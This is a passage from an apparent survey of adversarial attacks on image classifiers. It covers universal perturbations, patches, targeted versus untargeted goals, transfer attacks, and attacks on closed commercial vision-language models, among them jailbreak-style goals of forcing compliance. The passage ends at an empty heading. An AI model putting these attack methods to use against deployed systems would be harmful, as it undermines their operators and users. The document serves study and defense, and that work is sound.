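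They then drew random vectors of norm 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the top 100 directions and added them to images not used in the analysis. These vectors changed nearly 38 percent of labels, almost four times as many as random noise not restricted to the subspace. The effect of a universal perturbation therefore comes partly from lying in this subspace and partly from having the best direction within it.

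A rough calculation suggests why random vectors from the subspace do not fool many more images. In 100 dimensions, a vector of length 2,000 typically has a component of 200 along any one direction, well above the distance of 50 to the boundary. But that component is as likely to point away from the boundary as towards it. If each image had one flat boundary nearby, a random vector could push at most about half the images across it.

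#### Flat and curved boundaries

In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) examined whether flat boundaries can explain universal perturbations. They assume that every image is at distance 1 from its boundary and that the perpendiculars to these boundaries all lie in an m-dimensional subspace. They then prove that some vector v of length at most √(e·m)/δ changes the label of all but a fraction δ of images, if the attacker can either add or subtract v for each image.

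A linear classifier with 1,000 classes has m = 999. With δ = 0.15, the bound is 347 times the distance to the boundary, whereas the vector found for CaffeNet was about 40 times that distance. For deep networks, m is usually larger than the number of classes, which makes the bound even looser. The flat model therefore allows small universal vectors but does not explain why ones as small as CaffeNet's exist, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call it a partial explanation.

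Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a fuller explanation based on the curvature of the decision boundary. If the boundary bends around an image, moving the image parallel to the nearest edge eventually crosses it. Suppose an image is at distance 1 from the edge of a disc of radius 50, and the network changes its label outside the disc. Moving parallel to the nearest edge leaves the disc after about 10 units, in either direction. With a flat edge, the same movement would never reach the boundary. If the boundaries of most images bend this way along the same directions, a vector along one of those directions will change most labels, and so will the opposite vector. The researchers prove that small universal vectors exist under these conditions and report that deep networks have such shared directions.

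Later work partly supports this account. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) also found that different images largely share the same curved directions. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), most of the energy of universal perturbations lies in these directions. However, the same paper cautions that how easily an image can be attacked depends on its distance to the boundary, and a curved boundary is not necessarily closer than a flat one. The link between curvature and vulnerability has been observed in neural networks but need not hold for all classifiers.

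#### Features in the perturbation

Zhang and colleagues favour another explanation, that the perturbation contains features the network recognises. A pattern made to produce the label "sea lion" looks somewhat like a sea lion to people. They report that the network's output depends more on the universal perturbation than on the photograph, so the photograph acts as noise added to the pattern. They did not find this dominance for perturbations tailored to a single image.

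Park and colleagues studied universal perturbations on a ten-class version of ImageNet. They cut square patches out of targeted universal perturbations and found that the patches with the strongest effect were also the easiest for people to recognise as the target. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, whereas the success rate of image-specific perturbations fell to 10 percent, the rate expected by chance, after a shift of more than eight pixels.

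The recognisable patterns in universal perturbations contain real class features, but only a small part of those that image-specific attacks exploit. To measure this, Park and colleagues gave each training image a random label, added a perturbation aimed at that label, and trained a new network on the result, so that only the perturbations linked the images to their labels. The new network classified 74.5 percent of ordinary test images correctly when the perturbations were image-specific, but only 23.2 percent when they were universal.

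The geometric and feature accounts are compatible. Curvature explains why a short vector can cross many boundaries, and the feature account describes what that vector looks like and which label it produces.

### Dominant labels

The 2016 algorithm does not specify a wrong label, but some wrong labels occur much more often than others. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the class that most of its images received after the attack. The arrows formed separate clusters, and nearly all the arrows in each cluster pointed to the same label. The researchers suggest that these dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which makes them easy to reach from almost anywhere.

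*FG-UAP* (2022) reports the same concentration for a later untargeted attack. On every network tested, a few classes received a very high share of the predictions, although each ImageNet class starts with a 0.1 percent share. The most frequent label was always the one the network gave to the perturbation alone. This fits the feature account better than the suggestion about large regions, since the network seems to be classifying the perturbation rather than the photograph.

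In Ozbulak and colleagues' experiments with image-specific attacks, an image of a dog was usually misclassified as another kind of dog, because the attack moved it to a nearby class. A universal perturbation, by contrast, has to change the classification of dogs, lorries and teapots with one vector, and the easiest way to do so may be to add the same feature to every image.

The original class can still matter, particularly in smaller datasets. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022) mapped the wrong labels given to images in VOC2012, a set of photographs of everyday objects and animals. Some labels again stood out, but the strongest links were between labels of the same category, such as cat and dog.

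Dominant labels also limit what an untargeted universal attack can achieve. If a perturbation makes the model label every image "frog", the images it already labelled "frog" keep their label. On CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the images are frogs, this limits the fooling ratio to about 90 percent. On ImageNet, the limit is 99.9 percent.

An average can also hide classes that the attack barely affects. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) measured accuracy for each of 100 classes and found that many kept high accuracy under a single universal perturbation. Computing a separate perturbation for each class substantially lowered accuracy in all 100.

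### A goal or a scope?

Confidence reduction, untargeted misclassification and targeted misclassification each describe an output the attacker wants. "Universal" describes how many inputs one perturbation must work on. A universal attack can cause the same error as an ordinary attack.

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, accordingly treat the two questions as independent and get four kinds of attack. They tested all four on the Inception-v3 network with an L-infinity limit of 10:

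| | Any wrong label | One chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| A separate change for each image | 98.3% | 89.1% |
| One change for all images | 82.7% | 52.0% |

The left column gives fooling ratios, and the right column gives the share of images classified as the target class, averaged over ten random targets.

Other definitions also distinguish universality from an attack's goal. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) defines targeted and non-targeted attacks by their goal, and universal perturbations by the images they can be added to. Park and colleagues describe universality as the constraint that the perturbation must not depend on the input.

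It is clearer to treat universality as an attack's scope than as a further goal beside "targeted" and "untargeted". Listing it as a goal makes the categories overlap, because an attacker who wants a universal perturbation still has to decide whether any error will do or only a particular one. Universality is part of the goal in one sense, since an attacker who must prepare a sticker before knowing what the camera will see needs a change that works on many images.

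There also appears to be no sharp line between perturbations for one image and perturbations for many. Park and colleagues varied K, the number of images that share one perturbation, and repeated their experiment with randomly labelled training images. With K = 1, an ordinary targeted attack, the new network reached 74.5 percent accuracy. Accuracy was between 57 and 61 percent for K from 2 to 8, then fell to 34.3 percent for 16 images, 21.8 percent for 32 and 19.1 percent for 256.

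An attacker who sees each image can still use a universal perturbation, so the best image-specific attack does at least as well as the best universal one under the same limit. If an image-specific attack does worse, the attack is weak. On VGG-16, for example, Poursaeed and colleagues' universal perturbation changed 83.7 percent of labels, while their image-specific method changed only 80.8 percent. That method could have matched the universal result by applying the same perturbation to every image.

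### One label for every image

In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) made targeted universal perturbations for CIFAR-10, with each of the ten classes as the target. They trained a generator network that takes 100 random numbers as input and outputs a pattern, which the attacker scales down and adds to a photograph. Training changes only the generator, not the classifier, and the targeted loss is a version of Carlini and Wagner's objective. Different random inputs yield different perturbations, so one trained generator can supply many.

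Poursaeed and colleagues used a similar design on ImageNet a few months later. In the universal version, the generator receives one fixed random pattern, and its output is scaled to the norm limit. The classifier assigned the target class to 74.1 percent of images for "soccer ball", 63.6 percent for "knot" and 61.8 percent for "finch", and the perturbations contained shapes resembling the target. Hayes and Danezis had already produced targeted universal perturbations for CIFAR-10, and another group had done so for segmentation, so Poursaeed and colleagues' claim to be the first to present effective ones holds only for classification on ImageNet.

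### A chosen output for every pixel

A segmentation network labels every pixel in an image, for example as "road", "building" or "person". In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) attacked a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. To build the perturbation v, they repeatedly averaged the loss gradient over the training images, moved each entry of v by a small amount according to the sign of the averaged gradient, and clipped the result to the limit.

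In one attack, Metzen and colleagues chose the label map of one street and tried to make the network output it for every other scene. With an L-infinity limit of 10, 91.0 percent of pixels in unseen images received the desired label, compared with 60.9 percent for a limit of 2 and 96.3 percent for a limit of 20. Some pixels would probably have matched without an attack, because street scenes tend to have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides. But they also show that the predicted maps closely resemble the chosen street, while a person still sees the original scene in the altered photograph.

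Another attack was designed to hide pedestrians without changing the rest of the map. The desired output differs for each image, because every pedestrian pixel should take the label of the nearest pixel that is not a pedestrian. A single noise pattern hid 92 percent of pedestrian pixels in unseen images and preserved 86 percent of the background. This required giving pedestrian pixels a heavy weighting, because there are few of them. Without the weighting, the pattern hid only 41 percent of pedestrian pixels but preserved 96 percent of the background.

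Zhang and colleagues argue in their survey that a targeted universal attack can have only one target class, since a single perturbation is unlikely to send different images to different classes. But the pedestrian attack shows that one fixed pattern can produce different chosen outputs if those outputs follow a simple rule that depends on the image.

Metzen and colleagues also tried the street-map perturbation on PSPNet, a segmentation network with a different architecture. They measured agreement between maps by intersection over union, which divides the area two maps share by the total area they cover. The perturbation transferred only as an untargeted attack, since agreement with the correct map dropped from 75.8 to 8.8 percent but agreement with the attacker's map was only 9.5 percent.

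### Patches

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that the change be faint. Their attack completely replaces a small region of the picture and leaves the other pixels unchanged. It limits the patch's area rather than how much each pixel can change.

"Adversarial Patch" (Brown et al., 2017) makes a patch for target class t by maximising the average of log p(t | A(patch, x, location, transformation)), where A pastes the patch into image x. The average runs over random images, positions, rotations and sizes, so the same patch has to work across all of them. This makes the attack universal as well as targeted. In the paper's best-known demonstration, a network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97 percent confidence. With a printed sticker of the patch on the table, the network's label changed to "toaster" with 99 percent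 confidence.

Brown and colleagues' toaster-like sticker was far more effective at making classifiers answer "toaster" than a photograph of a real toaster pasted in at the same size, so its resemblance to a toaster doesn't fully explain the label. They suggest that classifiers learn to label a scene by its most prominent object, and that the sticker is more prominent to the network than any real object.

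Brown and colleagues contrast their patches with an earlier attack that fooled a network on most CIFAR-10 images by changing one pixel, 0.1 percent of each image's area. That attack was untargeted, chose its pixel for each image, and had access to the model. A patch that must cause a chosen error in any scene, at any position and on an unseen network has to be much larger. When Brown and colleagues pointed a commercial image-recognition app at their printed patch, the patch worked only if it filled a significant part of the picture.

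### Perturbations for some classes only

A universal perturbation that makes a system fail on every input is easy to notice. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) therefore looked for one fixed pattern that causes errors only on chosen classes. They concede that this is not strictly a universal attack, but keep the name because the attacker adds the pattern to every image.

A universal perturbation trained only on images of the chosen classes also disrupts the classification of other classes. In a test on CIFAR-100 with five chosen classes, it lowered accuracy by 63.2 percentage points on those classes and by 53.7 on the other 95. Zhang and colleagues then drew half of each training batch from the other classes and added a loss term that penalises changes to their predicted labels. This reduced the drops to 48.8 and 17.3 points, making the attack more selective but weaker on the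 chosen classes.

On ImageNet, with a limit of 15, their best result was for three classes of aircraft on ResNet-152. Accuracy fell by 78.7 points on aircraft and by 16.1 on everything else. However, aircraft make up only 150 of the 50,000 validation images, so the pattern caused a net loss of about 118 correct answers on aircraft and about 8,000 on other images. An operator might well notice a loss that large. For three classes of space objects on VGG-16, the pattern was barely selective, reducing accuracy by 20.0 points on those classes and by 18.5 on the rest.

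Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, added a target class, so that one pattern should make a network label photocopiers as castles, for example, without changing its labels for other objects. Because the attacker chooses both classes, the paper uses "targeted" for the source class as well and calls the desired wrong label the "sink class". Over ten such pairs on ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 15, two of the tested networks gave the chosen label to about 73 percent of source images and to 14 to 17 percent of images from other classes.

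Their formula also connects this attack with ordinary ones. The attacker seeks a single δ that sends most images in a set to the sink class. If the set contains one image, this is the usual targeted attack. If it contains every image, this is a targeted universal attack, and if it contains all images of one class, this is source/target misclassification for a pair of classes. The term that protects the other images adds a requirement that none of the usual names for attacker goals covers.

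Patches can also be designed to affect only certain classes. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), which introduces a collection of ready-made patches for testing classifiers, describes earlier work on patches that redirect only those classes to different target labels.

### Universal over prompts

Zhang and colleagues' survey describes universal triggers for attacking text classifiers. A trigger is a short sequence of words or word fragments that an attacker can attach to any input to get a specific prediction. Like a universal image perturbation, it is one fixed change used on many inputs, but no pixel limit applies.

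A vision-language model takes an image and a written prompt and replies in text, so a perturbation can be universal over prompts, images or both. An altered picture that produces the same reply whatever the user asks is universal over prompts but specific to one image. A faint pattern that makes the model misdescribe any photograph, but only in answer to "What is in this picture?", is universal over images but specific to one prompt. A perturbation v that is universal over both must work for most pairs of image and prompt. The 2016 definition cannot be used to distinguish these cases because it treats only the image as random.

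The desired output also needs a more careful definition, because there is no fixed list of labels. A targeted attacker may want an exact sentence, any sentence with a certain meaning, or compliance with requests that the model would otherwise refuse. An untargeted attacker cannot measure success by counting changed replies, since a model may word the same correct answer in several ways. A success rate for a universal attack on such a model is therefore meaningful only if it is reported with the images and prompts used and the rule for judging replies.

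## How much harder each goal is to reach

On a small linear classifier, the cost of each goal has an exact answer. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, x and y, and the model computes these scores for four classes:

- A: 0
- B: 3x + 4y − 1
- C: −6x + 8y − 5
- D: −2y − 3

At the origin, classes A, B, C and D score 0, −1, −5 and −3, so the model predicts A. DeepFool's formula divides each class's gap in score from A by the length of the difference between their weights. The resulting L2 distances to the boundaries with A are 1/5 = 0.2 for B, 5/10 = 0.5 for C and 3/2 = 1.5 for D. No third class scores higher at any of those three boundary points, so these distances are also the sizes of the smallest changes that reach each label.

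An untargeted attacker therefore needs a change of 0.2. An attacker with a randomly chosen target needs 0.73 on average, and one whose target is D needs 1.5, which is 7.5 times as much as the untargeted attacker needs.

The difficulty of confidence reduction depends on the threshold. A change of 0.1, half the distance to the boundary with B, lowers the probability of A from 0.70 to 0.60 without changing the label. At the boundary, A still has a probability of 0.49. Pushing it below 0.30 takes a change of about 0.37, so a strict enough threshold makes confidence reduction harder than untargeted misclassification.

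Now take a second input, (1, 1), which the model labels B.

| Input | To A | To B | To C | To D | Untargeted | Average target | Worst target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), class A | – | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1), class B | 1.2 | – | 0.914 | 2.5 | 0.914 | 1.54 | 2.5 |

Reaching D takes a perturbation of 2.5, although DeepFool's formula puts the boundary between B and D only 1.64 away. At the nearest point on that boundary, A scores higher than both, so the attacker has to move further until D also scores higher than A. For a chosen target, the distance to its boundary with the current class is therefore only a lower limit on the perturbation needed.

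### One change for several inputs

The smallest successful change for the first input, (0.12, 0.16), fails on the second because it pushes towards B, and the second input is already a B. The smallest successful change for the second input, about (−0.84, 0.37), moves both inputs into class C. It takes the first input to a point where C scores 3.0, A scores 0 and B scores −2.0.

No shorter vector can change both labels. Any vector that changes the label of (1, 1) is one of the changes open to an attacker who cares only about that input, and the shortest of those has length 0.914. The same argument holds for any classifier and any norm. If r(x) is the size of the smallest change that alters the label of x, and one vector v fools every input in a set S, then

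‖v‖ ≥ max of r(x) over all x in S.

The shortest vector that fools every input can be longer than the change any single input needs. Add a third input, (0, −3), which the model labels D and which needs a change of 1.5 straight upwards. That change leaves (1, 1) in class B. The shortest vector that fools all three inputs is (−0.33, 1.5), which has length 1.54. The excess over 1.5 is small in this example, but it grows when inputs need changes in conflicting directions, and for some sets of inputs no single vector works.

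A universal attacker usually has to fool only a stated share of inputs and can skip the hardest ones. Fooling two of the three inputs again takes a vector of length 0.914. In general, the vector must be at least as long as the budget at which separate attacks on each input would fool the same share. Real universal perturbations are much longer than a typical single-image change. The one that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for CaffeNet was about 40 times as long.

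The inequality does not show whether universal attacks are harder than targeted ones. In the example, a universal attack on the first two inputs needs a perturbation of size 0.914. This is larger than the average size needed for a targeted attack on the first input, but smaller than the size needed for its hardest target.

### Distortion on real networks

Carlini and Wagner compared the difficulty of different goals by running the same attacks with easy, random and hard targets. They attacked undefended networks, using 1,000 test images from each dataset. Their attacks reached every target on every image, so the goal affected only how large the change had to be. The table gives the average change in each norm, on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. For ImageNet, the first column of figures shows what they label untargeted, and "hardest label" means the least likely class.

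| Norm and dataset | Easiest label | Random label | Hardest label | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| L2, ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |
| L0, MNIST | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 3.9 |
| L0, CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 4.1 |
| L0, ImageNet | 48 | 410 | 5,200 | 108 |
| L-infinity, MNIST | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.8 |
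| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 2.1 |
| L-infinity, ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 2.5 |

In all three norms, the order matches the linear example, and the gap widens from MNIST to CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

The gap between untargeted and targeted attacks widens partly because of the number of classes. With k classes, an untargeted attacker can use whichever of the k − 1 wrong labels needs the smallest perturbation, while the hardest target is the label that needs the largest. If the perturbations needed for the existing labels stay the same, adding classes can only lower the minimum and raise the maximum. With two classes there is only one wrong label, so the minimum, average and maximum are equal and there is no gap.

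The gap could grow quickly with the number of classes. In a crude model with k classes, the sizes of the changes needed to reach the wrong labels are independent and spread evenly between zero and some upper limit. The expected maximum is then k − 1 times the expected minimum, or 9 times for ten classes and 999 times for a thousand. The measured L2 ratios are far lower, probably because every wrong label needs more than a tiny change and because a change that makes one label easier to reach often does the same for similar labels.

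The gap is wider for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST even though both have ten classes, partly because of how Carlini and Wagner counted. Their network classified only 80 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and they note that the easiest wrong label needs no change for the other fifth. Leaving those images out would raise the average for the easiest label from 0.17 to about 0.21 and lower the ratio from 3.0 to about 2.4. The ImageNet figures do not have this problem, because Carlini and Wagner used only images that the network had classified correctly.

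#### The norm matters more than the dataset

Reaching the least likely ImageNet class takes a perturbation 2.5 times as large as reaching the easiest one when measured in L-infinity, and 108 times as large in L0. A likely reason is that an L0 attacker changes the most useful pixels first, so each further pixel helps less, and an attacker with a harder target runs out of useful pixels early. Even so, the 5,200 pixels changed to reach the least likely class are only about 6 percent of the image. An L-infinity attacker changes all 268,203 pixel values at once, so a tiny increase in the limit on each change adds up to a large change in the scores.

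Rounding also reduces the L-infinity ratio. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file, so the smallest possible change is 1/255, or 0.0039. Their untargeted average of 0.004 is already about that small, and a finer scale might have shown a larger ratio.

Differences between datasets can also outweigh differences between goals. Dividing the L2 figures by the square root of the number of pixel values gives a typical change per value of 0.049 for the easiest label on MNIST and 0.004 for the least likely class on ImageNet. The hardest goal on ImageNet needed a change about eleven times smaller per value than the easiest goal on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner warn against comparing raw distortion between models for this kind of reason, but comparing ratios within one model is fairer.

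#### Weak attacks distort the gap

The fast gradient sign method greatly exaggerates the differences in difficulty between the goals. Carlini and Wagner tried every step length with this method and counted an attack as a failure only if none of them produced the target label.

| Fast gradient sign method | Easiest label | Random label | Hardest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 42% | 0% |
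| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| ImageNet | 100% | 2% | 0% |

The iterative version of the same method reached a random ImageNet target class 99 percent of the time and the least likely class 98 percent of the time. Images that the model assigns to those classes were close enough to reach, but they were not on the straight line that the one-step method follows.

The saliency-map attack also exaggerates the gap. On MNIST it changed 20 pixels for the easiest label and 180 for the hardest, a ninefold difference, while Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack needed 8.5 and 33, about a fourfold difference.

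Comparing results from different attacks can even make a targeted goal look easier than an untargeted one. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool, which is untargeted, averaged an L2 change of 0.85, while Carlini and Wagner's attack reached the hardest of the nine wrong labels with 0.51.

Harder goals can also appear to need smaller changes when an attack fails often and the average covers only its successes. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of objectives on MNIST, attacks using a probability-based objective succeeded on 80 percent of images for the easiest label, 44 percent for a random label and 18 percent for the hardest. The average size of the successful changes fell from 4.55 to 3.22 to 2.93, presumably because the difficult images had dropped out of the average. With their logit objective, which always succeeded, the average rose from 1.94 to 3.47 to 6.03.

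### When the attacker cannot see the model

All of those attacks used the gradients of the network they were meant to fool. Liu and colleagues found in 2016 that the gap is much wider for an attacker who has to rely on transfer.

The researchers used five ImageNet networks: three ResNets of different depths, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They chose 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, so that existing mistakes would not count as successful attacks. They then made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on the other four. For untargeted examples they recorded the remaining accuracy, and for targeted ones the share that received the target label, called the matching rate. They measured the size of each change by its root mean square, the typical shift of a pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255.

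Untargeted examples transferred well if the change was large. With a typical shift of about 23, the other networks' accuracy fell to between 5 and 39 percent, while random noise of the same size left it at 67 percent or more. Small changes hardly transferred, even without a target. With a shift of 1.2 to 1.6, the examples always fooled the network they were made on, but the others still classified 84 to 100 percent of them correctly. An untargeted attacker therefore needed more than ten times as much distortion to fool a hidden model as to fool a visible one.

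Targeted examples with a shift of 23 received the target label every time on the network they were made for, but only 0 to 4 percent of the time on another. Raising the shift to about 31 made no real difference. Even when Liu and colleagues counted any appearance of the target among the top five answers as a success, the best rate on another network at a shift of 23 was 11 percent.

To fix this, they attacked several networks at once, making each example on four of the five networks and testing it on the fifth.

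| Held-out network | Target label received | Target in top five | Accuracy left by untargeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 38% | 87% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% | 88% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 86% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 51% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 32% | 5% |

The untargeted examples in the last column had a typical shift of about 17, compared with about 30 for the targeted ones. So the ensemble made targeted transfer possible, but it was still harder than untargeted transfer. The results for ResNets look better partly because two other ResNets were always among the four networks used to make the examples.

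Liu and colleagues then sent some of the images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data and model they did not know. Of the targeted examples made on VGG-16, 57 percent received labels unrelated to the photograph, but only 2 percent received labels close to the target. For ensemble examples, the figures were 76 and 18 percent. Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's, so people had to judge which were close.

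### Why the chosen label gets lost

Part of the explanation is that few labels surround an image in any one direction. Liu and colleagues examined a plane of images through a photograph of an anemone fish, with one axis along VGG-16's gradient and the other in a random perpendicular direction. They labelled points across the plane with each of the five networks. VGG-16 assigned 10 different labels, the ResNets 9, 10 and 21, and GoogLeNet 21. For each network, at least 979 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels never appeared.

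A one-step attack searches along a single line, which crosses even fewer regions. This helps explain why the fast gradient methods rarely reached a target, however far they moved, even on the network whose gradient they used. The evidence is only partial, because the experiment used one photograph and a targeted attack computes its gradient for the target label, so it follows a different line from the one in this plane.

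The same plane shows why untargeted examples transfer. All five networks still recognised the fish in nearly the same region, so a change that moved the image out of that region for one network usually did so for the others. Further out, the networks assigned different labels, and even the three ResNets differed from one another.

Networks share some mistakes. When untargeted examples made on VGG-16 fooled two networks, both gave the same wrong label in 13 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the pair. That is far more than chance would produce among 999 wrong labels, but the networks still disagreed in most cases.

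In a hypothetical example, one network gives an altered cat picture probabilities of 0.40 for dog, 0.35 for fox and 0.25 for cat. Another gives 0.35 for dog, 0.40 for fox and 0.25 for cat. An untargeted attack has succeeded on both networks, but an attack that aims for "dog" has succeeded only on the first, although their probabilities are almost the same.

Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, put this into a formula. They imagine an ideal classifier that judges what an image really contains. Let γ be its margin for the target, the target's probability minus that of the strongest rival. Let κ be an upper limit on the average divergence between the ideal classifier and the real ones, where divergence means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If γ is positive, the share of real classifiers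 that predict the target is at least

1 − 2κ/γ².

A real classifier can miss the target only if it differs from the ideal one enough to overturn the margin, which requires a divergence of at least γ²/2. If the average divergence is at most κ, then at most a fraction 2κ/γ² of the classifiers can diverge that much. With κ = 0.05 and γ = 0.5, at least 60 percent of the classifiers must predict the target, but with γ = 0.25 the formula gives no guarantee.

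Targeted transfer is thus guaranteed when the image gives strong evidence for the target. The guarantee does not cover the usual small perturbations, because a faint perturbation gives an ideal observer no such evidence. Jiang and colleagues study attacks that may redraw the background and that add a secondary object, the carrier, beside the main subject. The target label transferred better when the carrier looked more like the target class. In their strongest version, the carrier is an actual object of the target class, so a classifier that reports that class has named something that is really in the picture. In their human study, they asked people whether the original subject was still the main content, which does not test whether the target label is false.

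### Targeted transfer since 2016

At a 2017 contest between attackers and defenders, the team that came third in the targeted track tested ten-step attacks built on single networks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that these attacks lowered the accuracy of other networks but, as in earlier tests, almost never produced the target label.

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a 2021 re-examination that found researchers had overestimated the difficulty of transferring target labels because they stopped their attacks after too few iterations, such as ten. With enough iterations, ordinary methods transferred target labels well. Replacing the usual loss with the target's logit alone improved the results further.

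The shrinking gradient of −log p(x, t) may explain why the logit helps. The derivative of this loss with respect to the target's logit is −(1 − p(x, t)). Once the substitute network gives the target a probability of 0.99, the derivative has shrunk to a hundredth of its starting size, so further changes to the logit barely reduce the loss. A logit has no upper limit, so an attack that maximises it keeps adding evidence for the target beyond that point, and a network that is harder to fool may need that extra evidence.

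Running an attack for more iterations helps most when the two networks already have much in common. In *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), the logit loss produced the target label for one pair of networks on 31.4 percent of 1,000 images after 20 iterations, 64.0 percent after 100 and 71.8 percent after 300. For the hardest pair, the rate rose only from 0.3 to 1.3 percent.

#### The same attacks under both goals

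Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran several attacks with and without a target. They made the adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The table averages their results over the seven other undefended networks, three of them convolutional and four vision transformers or close relatives.

| Attack | What it varies or disrupts | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
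|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | The image and the substitute network | 96.5% | 23.7% |
| L2T | The image, with transformations learned during the attack | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| BSR | The order and angle of image blocks | 84.5% | 27.0% |
| DeCoWA | The shape of the image, by warping | 81.8% | 25.9% |
| BFA | Internal features | 80.7% | 3.7% |

An attack's untargeted success rate is a poor guide to its targeted success rate. The five attacks' untargeted rates, in the first column of results, are within 16 points of each other, while their targeted rates, in the second, are spread over 74 points. BFA reached the target on only 24.8 percent of images even on its own ResNet-50. It suppresses some internal features and strengthens others, which seems to work better for pushing an image out of its class than into a particular new one.

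Wang and colleagues allowed 300 iterations for targeted attacks but only 10 for untargeted ones. On the Visformer network, L2T even succeeded more often with a target (93.6 percent) than without one (88.0 percent). Every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, so L2T must be able to exceed 88.0 percent on untargeted attacks with more iterations, and the real gap in difficulty between the two goals is wider than the table shows.

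Even so, L2T's 77.6 percent is far higher than the 0 to 4 percent of 2016. The weakest result was on the original vision transformer, ViT, where L2T reached the target on 41.5 percent of images and BSR on 4.4 percent.

Wang and colleagues draw two general conclusions that their figures only partly support. Their first conclusion is that attacks designed for targeted use mostly outperform those that were not. Yet L2T, which was not designed for targeted use, has the highest targeted average in their study. The best specialised attack of the same type is well behind it, at 54.0 percent on the same seven networks. Their second conclusion is that manipulating a network's internal features consistently beats manipulating its final logits. One feature-based method, which mixes in features from unrelated clean images, averaged 47.6 percent, against 14.6 percent for the plain logit loss. But two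 other methods they class as feature-based averaged only 9.2 and 6.4 percent.

The benchmark also tests Liu and colleagues' ensemble method, this time using four convolutional networks to make the adversarial images. The method fooled the four transformer-type networks on 32 to 68 percent of images without a target, but on fewer than 1 percent with one. The 2016 experiment could not have revealed this because it held out one convolutional network at a time. A newer ensemble, which samples many variants of a network instead of combining a few fixed ones, reached 15 to 69 percent on the same four transformer-type networks.

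Another benchmark, *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), compared 30 transfer attacks and found a clear improvement over seven years. The best untargeted attack, SIA, applies different transformations to different blocks of the image, and the best targeted one, the Bayesian attack, tunes the substitute network and draws many versions of it. The two differed only slightly, and both far outperformed the rest under either goal. The benchmark's ranking depends less on the goal than that of Wang and colleagues, perhaps because BlackboxBench covers methods published up to 2023.

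### Vision-language models

Attackers of vision-language models can define the target by meaning. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) alter one picture, within an L-infinity limit, until several openly available image encoders produce similar outputs for it and a second picture. They then ask a closed commercial model to describe the altered picture. The attack succeeds if the description fits the second picture.

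The method extends the older idea of imitating another image's internal representation. Jia and colleagues argue that matching only one summary of the whole picture is too coarse, because different encoders compress details differently. They therefore also match groups of local features, and give less weight to groups that have no good counterpart in the target picture. They suggest that forcing those matches would favour accidental similarities that exist in only one encoder. As in image classification, the evidence for the target has to remain effective when the model changes, whereas an untargeted attacker only has to disrupt the original interpretation.

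Jia and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed earlier transfer attacks on both open and closed models. In some of their examples, commercial models described an altered picture as if it were the target picture, so targeted transfer can work against commercial vision-language models too. Success rates on these models can't be compared directly with those on ImageNet classifiers, because many different sentences can describe the target picture well enough, while a classifier has to output one particular label out of a thousand.

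To test untargeted attacks, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) alters photographs and their captions together so that ALBEF, an older open model, no longer matches them, and then asks other models whether each pair matches. The paper's own attack succeeded on 69 to 94 percent of 5,000 pairs across three open models. An earlier attack, tested for comparison, succeeded on about 69 percent with two small versions of GPT-4.1, 47 percent with GPT-5 mini and 33 percent with GPT-5 nano.

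These rates are little help in judging how much easier it is to cause any error than a chosen one. The question has only two answers, so causing any error is the same as causing the chosen one, as it was for spam filters. And because the attack changes both the photograph and the caption, "no" may sometimes be correct.

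## How the attacker's goal changed the verdict on defenses

Targeted success is the stronger result for an attack, because an attacker who can make a model output a chosen wrong label can also make it err. For a defense, resistance to untargeted attacks is the stronger result, because if no small change can cause an error, the attacker can't use one to produce a chosen wrong label either. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) point out this asymmetry in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, where they analyse a defense that its developers had tested on ImageNet only against targeted attacks.

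### Why the order reverses

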